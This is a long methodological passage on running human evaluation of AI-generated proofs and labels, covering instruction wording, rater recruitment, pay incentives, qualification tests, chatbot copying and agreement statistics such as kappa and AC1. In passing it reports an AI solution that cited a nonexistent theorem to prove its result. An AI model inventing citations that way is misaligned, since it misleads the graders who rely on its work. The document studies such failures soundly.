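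A confidence score, say from 0 to 100, lets researchers separate a firm "incorrect" from a hesitant one, but asking for it may change the label. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets with and without a request for confidence. The request raised the share labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labelled hate speech by 1 point. A model's stated confidence was a better guide to how often it repeated its own label than to how often it agreed with people. Human raters may behave differently, so researchers who want confidence scores should test the form with and without the question.

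### Reference solutions, time limits and tools

Showing raters a reference solution saves them from solving the problem and helps them catch errors. Pandit and colleagues gave their annotators the official solutions. Grayzel suggests that a reference also makes judging easier for AI models. Cheap models with a reference matched expensive models, while another study found that cheap models without a reference were about 10% less accurate.

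Raters who are given a reference solution may treat it as the only way to solve the problem. In First Proof, one solution answered a question about random processes by a different method from the human solution, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. A rater who checked it line by line against the human solution might have marked most of it wrong. To guard against this, the *Hard2Verify* instructions warned that the reference was not the only valid approach. In a legibility study, the reference has to stay hidden, because a rater who could compare its final answer with the model's would not need to read the model's solution.

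The time limit also depends on the purpose. Kirchner and colleagues' 45-second limit was part of what they measured. For training labels or benchmark scores, a limit mostly adds errors, so recording the time makes more sense than restricting it. Thorough checking took an average of 90 minutes per solution in *Hard2Verify*.

If there is a time limit, the instructions must tell raters what to do when time runs out. Kirchner and colleagues asked for a best guess. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time when they finish, but run out of time on 20% of solutions and then guess at random. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The form should record when a rater ran out of time, because otherwise nobody can tell these raters from slightly careless ones who always finish.

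The choice of permitted tools also depends on the aim. A rater with a calculator would have caught the wrong division in the paint problem immediately, which is a good reason to provide one if the aim is an accurate label, but to withhold it if the aim is to learn what an unaided reader notices. Pandit and colleagues allowed the internet, Python, the algebra program Mathematica and language models, all "strictly as assistive aids". Language models are the most doubtful of these, because a rater who relies on one may miss the same errors it does, and the label is meant to be a human's. Consulting colleagues can have a similar effect. First Proof let its referees ask each other mathematical questions, but only for clarification, and required them to make their own judgements.

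### "Unsure" and the written reason

A rater who can't decide and has no "unsure" button has to guess, and the guess looks like any other label. Adding the button lets raters skip the hard solutions, so their accuracy on the rest can overstate how well they judge the whole set. Suppose a rater judges 100 solutions, clicks "unsure" on 20 and gets 76 of the other 80 right. Accuracy is 95% on the labelled solutions but 76% on the whole set. Reporting both figures solves much of the problem. A forced choice is usually simpler for a legibility study, while "unsure" is useful for training data because it identifies the solutions that need a second reader.

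Writing a reason takes raters time, but the reason shows which standard they applied. We know about the dispute over First Proof's attributed "fact" only because the referees wrote reports. Requiring a reason may also make raters read more carefully, since they have to locate any error they suspect.

A form that demands a reason only for "incorrect" can backfire, because raters can then avoid writing by accepting the solution. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) note in *Annotation Sensitivity* that survey respondents often settle for an answer that is good enough, and sometimes give false answers to shorten a questionnaire. Raters who did this would accept more incorrect solutions. The obvious remedy is to ask for a sentence either way, naming the first error if the solution is wrong or the step that most needed checking if it is right.

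### Wording, layout and order

Even when a campaign has settled all of this, details of the form can change the labels. Kern and colleagues tested this with 917 crowd workers and the 3,000 tweets that Reiter and colleagues later gave to language models. Workers had to say whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Each was randomly assigned one of five versions of the task, which used identical definitions and differed only in how the questions were arranged.

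| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

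The single screen needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common design. It produced the fewest positive labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set of labels. For offensive language, the classifier trained on single-screen labels performed worst, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative examples) of 77.2%, against 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Workers also gave a label less often when it was assigned to their second pass through the tweets than to their first, possibly because they were tired.

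An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect of question order. Workers labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came second. The order of the items can also matter. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who reported that several highly subjective texts in a row led to lower subjectivity scores for the texts that followed. This is one person's impression, but the paper lists similar effects in other tasks, including hate speech and offensive language annotation (Beck and colleagues, 2024). Similarly, a rater who has just read several very bad proofs may give a mediocre one a higher score than they otherwise would.

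The best recent evidence on wording comes from language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) rephrased an instruction in several ways meant to preserve its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms made little difference, but rearranging the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other phrasings. People appear to be less sensitive than models to the design of a task, at least for tweets. Reiter and colleagues calculated that the share of positive labels had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across Kern's five human versions. The figure was almost 6 across 12 versions for language models, even though a model given the same version repeatedly was very consistent. Consistent labels from one version therefore don't guarantee that another reasonable version would give the same result.

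None of these experiments used mathematical solutions. Kern and colleagues note that questions of opinion are more sensitive to wording and order than questions of fact, so the effects should be smaller when raters check a division than when they judge whether a tweet is offensive. But whether a gap in a solution is "minor" is closer to a matter of opinion, and the effects there may well be as large as for tweets.

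Examples in the instructions need particular care. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language benchmarks for which crowd workers had written questions. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one phrasing pattern, and the same patterns appeared in about 60% of what the workers wrote. When the researchers collected new questions for two of the benchmarks without showing examples, the pattern became much rarer. These workers were writing questions, not judging solutions, so the result applies to rating only by analogy. But if every wrong solution in the instructions contains an arithmetic slip, raters will probably look for arithmetic slips and overlook a missing case. The researchers recommend varied examples, ideally with a different random selection for each worker. Adding more examples did not necessarily help.

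### One gap and two readings

Suppose the task is to prove that √2 + √3 is irrational, and a model writes: "Suppose √2 + √3 is a rational number q. Squaring gives q² = 5 + 2√6, so √6 = (q² − 5)/2, which is rational. But √6 is irrational, so this is a contradiction." The instructions read: "Mark the proof correct if it is complete and rigorous. Ignore minor gaps."

Everything in the proof is true, but it doesn't show that √6 is irrational. One rater considers this well known, calls the omission a minor gap and clicks "correct". Another thinks proving this is the main difficulty of the exercise, finds the proof incomplete and clicks "incorrect". Both know how to fill the gap. If √6 = m/n in lowest terms, then m² = 6n², so m is even. Writing m = 2k gives 2k² = 3n², so n is even too, and the fraction was not in lowest terms.

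Both raters are following the instructions, and the effect on a benchmark can be large. If 40 of 100 proofs are flawless, 20 have a gap of this kind and 40 are wrong, lenient raters will report a score of 60% and strict raters 40%, though neither group has made a mistake. A majority vote would only show which reading of the instructions is more common among the raters.

A repaired version could read:

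> Mark the proof "correct" if every statement is true and follows from what comes before. The proof may use any result from a first-year university textbook without proving it (for example, that √6 is irrational), if the result's conditions hold and the result is not the claim to be proved. It may skip a step if you are sure that a first-year student could fill it in and that nobody would need to check the repair. Otherwise, mark the proof "incorrect". In either case, name the most important fact or step that the proof leaves out.

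Now both raters should click "correct". A course that teaches irrationality proofs might prefer the opposite rule, "The proof must justify every claim that a number is irrational", under which both should click "incorrect". Either rule works, as long as the campaign chooses one.

The condition about the claim to be proved was needed for one First Proof solution, which quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to an earlier paper that contains no such theorem, and deduced the result in a few lines. For research-level work, the instructions should also tell raters to check that cited results exist.

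### Trying the instructions out

Instructions need a pilot because the person who wrote them is usually the last to notice that they can be read in two ways. Pandit and colleagues began by labelling three solutions themselves. They then went through samples with the annotators, asked for feedback and revised the instructions over several rounds, before releasing the work in batches and spot-checking each batch. First Proof's editors, by contrast, supplied their test for minor gaps after referees had asked about the boundaries. The test was sensible, but a trial on a few old proofs might have raised the question sooner.

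A random sample of solutions may contain few difficult cases, so the pilot should include some on purpose: a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, a valid method that differs from the reference, a theorem cited without proof, a missing case, and a correct proof that is badly written. Several raters should judge each one independently and write down their reasons, so that the organisers can tell why they disagree. If one rater overlooked an error and accepts the correction once someone points it out, the instructions may be fine. If the raters see the same gap and still disagree, the instructions need another sentence.

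The pilot should also show how long raters take, how often they run out of time and how often they click "unsure". If most raters reach the time limit, the campaign may be measuring reading speed, and if almost none do, the limit has little effect. Raters' judgements of solutions with well-established labels give a first idea of whether they accept too many incorrect solutions or reject too many correct ones.

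A small pilot can't show that the wording makes no difference. The largest gap in hate-speech labels between Kern's five versions was 6.7 percentage points. With 100 judgements per version, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, so a pilot of that size would often miss it. With 1,000 per version, the standard error is about 2 points, or somewhat more because judgements by the same rater resemble each other. For most campaigns, the written reasons will be more informative than the percentages. But if two wordings seem reasonable and the result matters, it is worth assigning raters to them at random during the main campaign and reporting both figures.

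Once the pilot reveals no new disagreements about the standard, the organisers should finalise the wording and set the pilot labels aside, since raters produced them under different instructions. If a new kind of gap appears later and the rule has to change, raters need to rejudge the affected solutions from every model in the comparison. Otherwise, solutions from different models may be judged by different standards, depending on when raters saw them.

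## Recruiting, testing and paying raters

Raters need some knowledge of the subject to apply even clear instructions. The repaired rule for the irrationality proof allows a solution to skip any step that a first-year student could fill in, and a rater who never took a first-year course can't apply it. Organisers therefore have to find people who can do the task, confirm that they can, and pay them in a way that rewards careful work.

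### Who should do the rating

A campaign can recruit from a crowd platform, train contractors, hire experts, or have the researchers rate the solutions themselves. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), describes crowd workers as fast and cheap but variable in quality and training. (Gordon works at Prolific, a platform that recruits crowd workers.) For a word problem like the paint example, crowd workers may be good enough. On harder material, a rater who can't follow the argument has to judge it mostly by how fluent it sounds, and will probably accept too many wrong solutions.

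Crowd workers also tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, with lower incomes. This hardly matters for checking whether 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25, and Eckman and colleagues prioritize expertise over representativeness for niche tasks. It matters more in a legibility study, because the result describes the people who did the judging. If crowd workers judge 75% of a set of solutions correctly and mathematics teachers judge 90% correctly, both figures can be right, but a developer writing for school pupils shouldn't rely on the teachers' figure.

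Trained contractors spend longer on one project and learn its rules. Their labels become more consistent, partly because they all learned from the same people. If the trainer treats a missing case as a minor flaw, the contractors will too, and their high agreement will make the error hard to notice. Practice also makes contractors less like the ordinary readers that legibility studies are usually about.

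Researchers who rate solutions themselves know exactly what they meant by "correct", but the result they hope for may bias their ratings. Hiding which model wrote each solution helps, though someone who has read hundreds of a model's solutions may recognise its style. It is safer for researchers to label a small set of solutions for testing other raters.

### Experts in their own fields

Raters of specialist work need expertise in the particular field, which a doctorate in mathematics doesn't guarantee. For *QEDBENCH*, a benchmark of university-level proofs, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people with at least some doctoral-level training and gave them only problems from the fields in which they published. Five models attempted 272 problems in ten subjects, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently, and a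 third settled disagreements. For each proof, graders provided a score from 0 to 1, a justification, and a copy marked up to show the errors. The grading took more than 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per proof, counting all its graders' time.

The errors in the proofs suggest why a rater's field matters. Solutions to one graph theory problem left out the requirement that the graph be connected, and solutions to an algorithms problem assumed that a graph was finite so that the induction would end. Any mathematician could probably find these gaps with enough time, but a graph theorist would look for the missing condition straight away. The study had no comparison group of experts from other fields, so we can't tell how many errors the raters caught because they were matched to problems in their field.

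Experts have biases too, and can fill in a missing step so easily that they don't notice it is missing. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts grading complex analysis accepted unstated steps that some AI judges penalised. The rubric allowed this for steps that a specialist would find trivial. Elsewhere the experts were stricter than the rubric seemed to require, and often took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a model used an advanced theorem to skip the central derivation. Gonzalez and colleagues see this as a strength of human grading. It may be, but it also suggests that the experts partly replaced the written standard with their own. With only one or two experts per problem, one person's standard can decide a score.

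### Testing raters before they start

A qualification test asks candidates to judge items that the researchers or other experts have already labelled. *DigiData* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one for a dataset of recordings of people carrying out tasks in phone apps. More than 100 contractors practised on an older dataset, judging whether each recording achieved its goal, and then took a test on recordings that the research team had labelled. Candidates lost 16 points for a wrong verdict and 4 for a spelling mistake or unclear sentence, so four badly written explanations lowered a score as much as one wrong judgement. Organisers who mainly need correct verdicts would do better to score verdicts and writing separately.

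Even when raters pass such a test, we can tell little about the quality of the final labels unless we know how the organisers combine the raters' judgements. Sun and colleagues give two different accounts of how they did this. According to their appendix, two people reviewed every recording and both had to approve it. According to the main text, an AI judge reviewed the recordings first, people reviewed only those it rejected, and approval by either was enough. If each judge wrongly approves 10% of the recordings that should be rejected, independently of the other, the first procedure approves 1% of them and the second 19%.

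People can also pass a short test by luck. The table shows how likely raters of different ability are to pass if each question has two possible answers.

| Rater's true accuracy | 3 questions, all right | 10 questions, at least 8 right | 20 questions, at least 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 12.5% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 34% | 38% | 24% |
| 90% | 73% | 93% | 96% |

A twenty-question test excludes nearly all the guessers but still admits about a quarter of the mediocre raters. A longer test takes little time if the questions are short word problems, but grading even twenty olympiad proofs at 90 minutes each would take 30 hours, so organisers of proof-grading campaigns have to rely more on a candidate's publications or previous work.

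If 16 of the 20 solutions in a rater test are correct, someone who clicks "correct" every time will pass. A test should therefore have equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, with a separate pass mark for each kind, and some of the incorrect solutions should be convincing.

In their study of how training can make models more misleading, Wen and colleagues first had each candidate judge ten items, and read the candidates' written reasons as well as their verdicts. This screening cut the candidates from 45 to 35 for questions about long texts, and from 20 to 10 for computer programs. The people they removed included some who agreed with the model blindly, and some who wrote a test with input in the wrong format and then blamed the program for failing it.

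A test shows what raters can do when they know someone is checking, but not whether they will still be reading carefully in the third week. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) had 64 raters judge AI feedback on short stories, after a tutorial and a quiz on three stories that experts had marked. After every batch, they compared raters on agreement with others and time per story, and regraded the work of anyone who stood out. They had to replace about 360 responses, roughly 6% of the total, all from people who had passed the quiz. Some may have passed by luck and others may have stopped trying. Hidden test items during the main work can catch both.

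### Paying by the item, by the hour or for accuracy

Payment per item makes costs predictable but rewards speed. If each solution pays $1, a rater who spends four minutes reading it carefully earns $15 an hour, while one who glances at it for thirty seconds earns $120. Hourly pay removes this incentive, though raters can then work slowly or inattentively without losing money. Hourly pay is usually better for long proofs, because the time they need varies enormously and a fixed fee would penalise a rater who happened to get one that takes four hours.

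A bonus for accuracy still rewards speed, because it is usually paid per item. For questions about long texts, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one, with a limit of three minutes per question. A rater who uses all three minutes and is right 80% of the time earns an average of $2.70 per question, or $54 an hour. One who guesses between the two answers after twenty seconds earns an average of $2.25 per question, or $405 an hour. The form also asked for a reason, which slows guessers down, and the number of questions was limited, but the bonus alone would not have made careful reading the most profitable strategy.

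Accuracy pay also needs a reference label. Researchers have one for every solution in a legibility study, but a campaign for training labels usually has one only for its test items. Raters who know how the organisers will score them have a reason to predict the reference label instead of giving their own judgement. In the paint example, a rater who notices that a solution reached $75 by faulty reasoning loses money by saying so if the reference label depends only on the final answer. Paying for agreement with other raters has a similar effect, because someone who sees a subtle error may expect the others to miss it.

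### When certainty always pays

For programs, Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were and made the pay depend on the answer:

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Let *p* be the probability that a rater gives to their own verdict being right. Claiming full confidence pays an average of 9*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 8*p* dollars, and claiming 75% pays 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*, so full confidence pays more whenever *p* exceeds 1/6. A rater can always choose the likelier of the two verdicts, so *p* never needs to be below 1/2, and a rater who wants to earn as much as possible should never use the middle buttons. Even someone with no idea which verdict is right earns an average of $5 by claiming to be certain, compared with $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by admitting that they are unsure.

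Under a proper scoring rule, raters earn the most on average by stating their real confidence. The best-known example subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the error. A rater who states confidence *q* could receive 9 − 8(1 − *q*)² dollars when right and 9 − 8*q*² dollars when wrong. Full confidence then pays $9 or $1, as before, 75% confidence pays $8.50 or $4.50, and "unsure" pays $7 either way. The next table compares the average pay under the two schemes.

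| Rater's real belief *p* | Wen and colleagues: 100% / 75% / unsure | Proper rule: 100% / 75% / unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **$5.00** / $3.00 / $2.00 | $5.00 / $6.50 / **$7.00** |
| 0.75 | **$7.00** / $3.50 / $2.00 | $7.00 / **$7.50** / $7.00 |
| 0.95 | **$8.60** / $3.90 / $2.00 | **$8.60** / $8.30 / $7.00 |

The best choice under the proper rule (in bold) is always the button closest to what the rater believes. It changes from "unsure" to 75% at *p* = 0.625 and from 75% to 100% at *p* = 0.875, which are the midpoints between the buttons.

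However, the squared rule also pays $7 to someone who clicks "unsure" without reading anything. Reading until they are certain would earn them only $2 more. Under the original scheme, it earns $4 more on average than a confident guess. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they acknowledge that their scheme is "not a proper scoring rule" and that readers should treat the confidence labels with caution. If the squared rule paid $2 for "unsure" and still paid $9 for a confident right answer, it would have to charge raters $19 for a confident wrong one, which few people would accept.

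The scheme does little harm to the main error rates, which depend only on the side the rater chose. The study's confidence figures are less reliable, because they reflect not only what raters believed but also how well they understood the payments and how much they disliked risk. It would be simpler to pay raters for their time and verdict, and ask for their confidence without attaching money to it. Raters would then have less reason to exaggerate, but also less reason to think hard about the number.

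### The people doing the work

On 4 December 2026, advertised rates for US residents in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* from the job board AITraining.jobs. These rates don't account for unpaid waiting or how many hours a worker gets. Eckman and colleagues note that many crowd workers earn less than the minimum wage and have no job security. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists unpaid training, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure among the problems.

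Better-paid work can be just as insecure. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a news feature in Chinese, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewer screened her for Mercor, a training-data company that says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week. She had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. The project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. Her next offer, to evaluate chatbot conversations, came on a Sunday evening, and the induction was 45 minutes after she signed. She worked until she had to sleep because she was worried that this job would end too.

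This is one person's account, but many raters probably share the incentive to do as much as possible today, even when tired, because the work may disappear tomorrow. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) includes people with full-time jobs who do this work in their spare hours and may already be tired when they start. Organisers can cap daily hours, as OpenAI's 2024 campaign capped total hours, but a cap works better if raters know how much work there will be and when it will end. Paying for training time and explaining how the organisers measure quality would also address two of the US workers' complaints.

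### False identities and shared accounts

A high hourly rate also attracts people who aren't qualified. Most of the raters who judged answers about long texts for Wen and colleagues reported their own occupations, such as teacher or editor. QEDBench matched experts to problems by their publications, which are easier to check. A skills test is often more useful than either, because a false degree does little harm if the person judges well.

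But the person who passes the test may hand the account to someone else. A rater can also open several accounts, so three "independent" labels may come from one person. Repeated internet addresses are some evidence of this. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey of AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, kept one good response from an address that appeared up to three times, since members of a household may share a connection. It discarded all responses from an address that appeared more often in rapid succession. Raters in the same university department could trigger such a rule innocently, so it is better to ask them before excluding anyone. Sudden changes in speed, writing style or accuracy suggest that several people are using one account. A second test halfway through, or a short call in which the rater explains a recent verdict, would catch some of these cases.

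### Verdicts copied from a chatbot

A rater who is qualified and seems honest can still paste the solution into a chatbot and submit its verdict. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models when producing text, and Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had observed chatbot use, though this doesn't show how many workers do it. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

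These figures all concern writing. A click on "correct" has no style to show that it was copied, so the share of copied verdicts could be higher or lower and would be hard to measure. Researchers most often mentioned AI-like writing and unusually fast completion as signs, and almost a third had noticed very similar answers from different workers. Organisers can check text for AI-like style and similar wording, which is another reason to ask for a written explanation with each verdict. Wen and colleagues removed some programming candidates because their evaluations read like ChatGPT's. They also disabled copying so that raters couldn't paste the code elsewhere, though raters could still photograph the screen.

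Fully automated participants still seem to be rare on most crowd platforms. But in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) found that some could complete a survey for a few cents or less, and that no single check caught them all.

Copied verdicts do more damage than random errors at the same rate, because raters who copy from the same source make the same mistakes. In the earlier majority vote, three raters each independently accept 20% of the wrong proofs. The table shows how many the majority accepts if some of the raters instead copy from one chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. The chatbot is either exactly as good as the raters or accepts 38% of wrong proofs, the rate Gonzalez and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 Pro in QEDBench when they compared it with the experts.

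| Raters who copy | Chatbot accepts 20% | Chatbot accepts 38% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| One of three | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| Two or three | 20% | 38% |

Once two raters copy the chatbot's verdicts, its verdict becomes the final one in every case. Those two raters also agree on 100% of the wrong proofs, compared with 68% for two honest raters.

Chatbots may also make different mistakes on different models' solutions, which would distort a comparison between models. Gonzalez and colleagues found very little favouritism within model families, between −0.014 and +0.033 on their scale from 0 to 1. More might have been expected, since a chatbot judging its own work may repeat the mistake it is supposed to find. Two of their seven AI judges gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, so raters who copied those judges would favour models that write in that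 style. Leniency also varied by subject. One judge's scores in combinatorics were 0.36 above the experts' on average, while other judges were harsher than the experts in complex analysis.

GPT-5.2 Pro is no longer current, and newer models may well judge better. A good chatbot is probably already more accurate than a tired contractor on some proofs. But a developer who wants a chatbot's verdicts can get them more cheaply by using it directly, and will then know where they came from. In a legibility study, raters who copy a chatbot's verdicts defeat the purpose even if every verdict is right, because the study then measures how easily a chatbot, rather than a person, can check the solutions.

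Of the researchers who had seen chatbot use and taken precautions against it, about two thirds had warned workers not to use chatbots. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning may also give workers the idea of using one. Another option is to ask raters at the end whether they used AI and promise that the answer won't affect their pay, as Rilla and colleagues did in their survey. If the campaign allows chatbots, raters should record their own verdict before they consult one, because Eckman and colleagues warn that people who see an AI's answer first may go along with it. Recording verdicts both before and after also lets the organisers see how often raters changed their minds.

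## Checking the raters while the campaign runs

Raters who passed a good test can still get tired, misread a rule or start copying from a chatbot. If the organisers notice within a few days, they can talk to the rater and collect the affected labels again. Several easy checks help them notice, but almost all of them miss mistakes that raters share with each other or with the person checking their work.

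### Hidden test items and timing logs

A hidden test item is a solution with a known label that the organisers mix in with the ordinary work. Raters don't know which solutions these are, so their answers show how they judge ordinary work.

If the hidden items include both correct and incorrect solutions, they measure the false acceptance and false rejection rates directly, but a handful per rater gives only rough estimates. If a rater accepts two of ten incorrect hidden items, the estimated false acceptance rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. Accepting 20 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 13% and 29%, but few campaigns can spend that much of a rater's time on solutions they have already labelled. For an individual rater, hidden items will mainly detect a severe failure, such as accepting eight of the ten. Pooling all the raters gives a much better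 estimate for the group, as long as they see different items. If 75 raters judge the same ten incorrect solutions, their 750 judgements still cover only ten solutions.

Organisers pick hidden items whose labels they are sure of. These are probably easier than the rest, so the measured error rates will tend to be too low. Organisers can also mislabel an item. If they miss a gap in a proof and label it correct, a rater who spots the gap will be marked wrong. When several good raters disagree with the label on the same item, it is worth rechecking the item before contacting them.

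A timing log records when a rater opens each solution and submits a verdict. It costs nothing and needs no known labels. A rater's times are best compared with other raters' times on the same solutions, because a short word problem takes much less time than a three-page proof. Someone who takes eight seconds where others take forty probably isn't reading the solution, although an expert who knows the problem may be that fast. Long times are even harder to interpret, since a rater can leave the page open while taking a break or waiting for a chatbot's answer. Logs are therefore best used to decide whose work to inspect first.

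### Spot checks

In a spot check, somebody inspects a random sample of finished labels. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spot-checked the labels in *MultiWorldBench*, where three annotators compared AI-generated videos. The researchers inspected 20% of each batch, and if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong, a different annotator relabelled the whole batch.

With a batch of 100 labels, this means inspecting 20 and rejecting the batch if three or more are wrong. Because the sample is small, a batch with an error rate above 10% can still pass. If 15% of the labels in a large batch are wrong, the chance of finding at most two errors among 20 is 0.85²⁰ + 20 × 0.15 × 0.85¹⁹ + 190 × 0.15² × 0.85¹⁸, or about 40%. The table gives the chance of passing for other error rates, and for a sample of 100 under the same 10% rule.

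| Labels that are wrong | Passes with 20 inspected | Passes with 100 inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 68% | 58% |
| 15% | 40% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% | 1% |

The small sample also rejects 8% of batches that are well within the limit. Relabelling a rejected batch doesn't guarantee good labels either, because new labels that are no better than the old ones again have a 40% chance of passing. Organisers who can't inspect 100 labels per batch can add up each rater's results over several batches.

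In a spot check, inspectors who can see the original label may be inclined to confirm it and so miss errors. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, had experts record how 100 machine learning papers had produced their data, and a second expert then reviewed and corrected each expert's annotations. When the researchers later rechecked 100 data points with the help of GPT-4.1 mini's answers, they found that 26% were still wrong, many because they confused human-written annotations with model-generated ones. The model may have influenced the recheck, so the 26% figure is uncertain, but it suggests that reviewers can miss many errors when they read over someone else's answers. It is safer for the second person to label the solution without seeing the first label, and then to compare the two.

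### Agreement and chance

The simplest way to compare two sets of labels is percent agreement, the share of solutions on which two raters give the same label. On its own it can be misleading, because raters can agree by chance. If two raters each click "correct" at random on 90% of solutions, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them on average.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

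κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The chance agreement *p*ₑ is the product of the two raters' shares of "correct" labels plus the product of their shares of "incorrect" labels, as in the 82% above.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, its *p*ₑ is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of solutions that the two raters mark correct. If both raters mark half of the solutions correct, *p*ₑ is 0.5 for both statistics, so they give the same result. If both mark 90% correct, *p*ₑ is 0.82 for kappa and 0.18 for AC1.

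The choice mattered a great deal in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. People wrote some of the reviews and AI models wrote the rest. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. For 27 of the papers, two scientists did this independently.

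| | Human-written criticisms | AI-written criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Both scientists said "correct" | 470 | 273 |
| One said "correct", the other "not correct" | 87 | 42 |
| Both said "not correct" | 11 | 25 |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

(The counts follow from the published agreement and the number of criticisms that both scientists rated on the next question, which they answered only for correct ones.)

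On a common scale, AC1 for the human-written criticisms is "almost perfect" and kappa is "slight". Kappa is low almost entirely because the scientists said "correct" so often. If each said it 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be (0.847 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.15. At the actual rate of 90.4%, kappa is 0.12.

Kim and colleagues treat the gap as a well-known paradox of kappa on lopsided data and use AC1 as their main measure. Kappa can indeed be low even when raters are good. Two raters who each make independent mistakes on 5% of solutions agree on 90.5% of them. Their kappa is 0.81 if half of the solutions are correct, but 0.25 if 98% are. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that raters are careless, and kappas aren't comparable across campaigns with different mixes of solutions.

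But AC1 overstates the agreement here. Two raters who click "correct" at random 90% of the time would have an AC1 of 0.78, only slightly below the 0.81 in the study. The counts are more informative than either statistic. Of the 98 human-written criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected only 11, and chance alone would produce about five. Of the 67 AI-written criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected 25. The scientists agreed fairly well that most criticisms were sound but hardly at all on which of the human-written ones were wrong, and a campaign that needs to catch errors depends on raters agreeing about which items are wrong.

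The form may have contributed to the disagreement. It asked whether the main point was "correct and clearly stated", and told scientists to choose "Not Correct" if they had even a slight doubt. One scientist may have rejected a criticism because it was vague, while the other accepted it because it was true. The scientists also had no training or calibration session beforehand. Organisers who see a pattern like this in the first week should compare some of the cases where raters disagreed, and perhaps rewrite the question.

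### What 90.4% agreement says about accuracy

The proofs in Dekoninck and colleagues' Open Proof Corpus (2025) were more evenly split, with 43% marked correct. If the double-graded proofs had the same split, the judges' 90.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80.

The grading took four weeks. In a pilot, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs. Roughly 35% of these were graded by two judges, compared with about 10% over the whole project. Doing more double grading in the pilot is a sensible way to spend the money, because it reveals problems with the instructions while there is still time to fix them. Judges could also abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain, but did so for fewer than 3% of proofs.

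Dekoninck and colleagues list the 90.4% as the human result in a table of judging accuracy, next to 89.3% for GPT-5. But the 90.4% is how often two people agreed. If their errors are independent, a single judge is wrong only about 5% of the time. The sampling error of ±2.6 points on the agreement gives a range of 3.6% to 6.5% for that error rate.

The comparison with GPT-5 is still fair, because its 89.3% also measures agreement with a fallible human label. If its errors are independent of the judges', the same reasoning gives GPT-5 an error rate of about 6%. The judges and GPT-5 were close in accuracy, and both were probably more accurate than the table suggests.

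The average also does not show which kinds of mistakes the judges made. The project's coordinator reviewed disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof. If all of them arose this way, the judges rejected hardly any correct proofs but accepted between 8% and 9% of the wrong ones.

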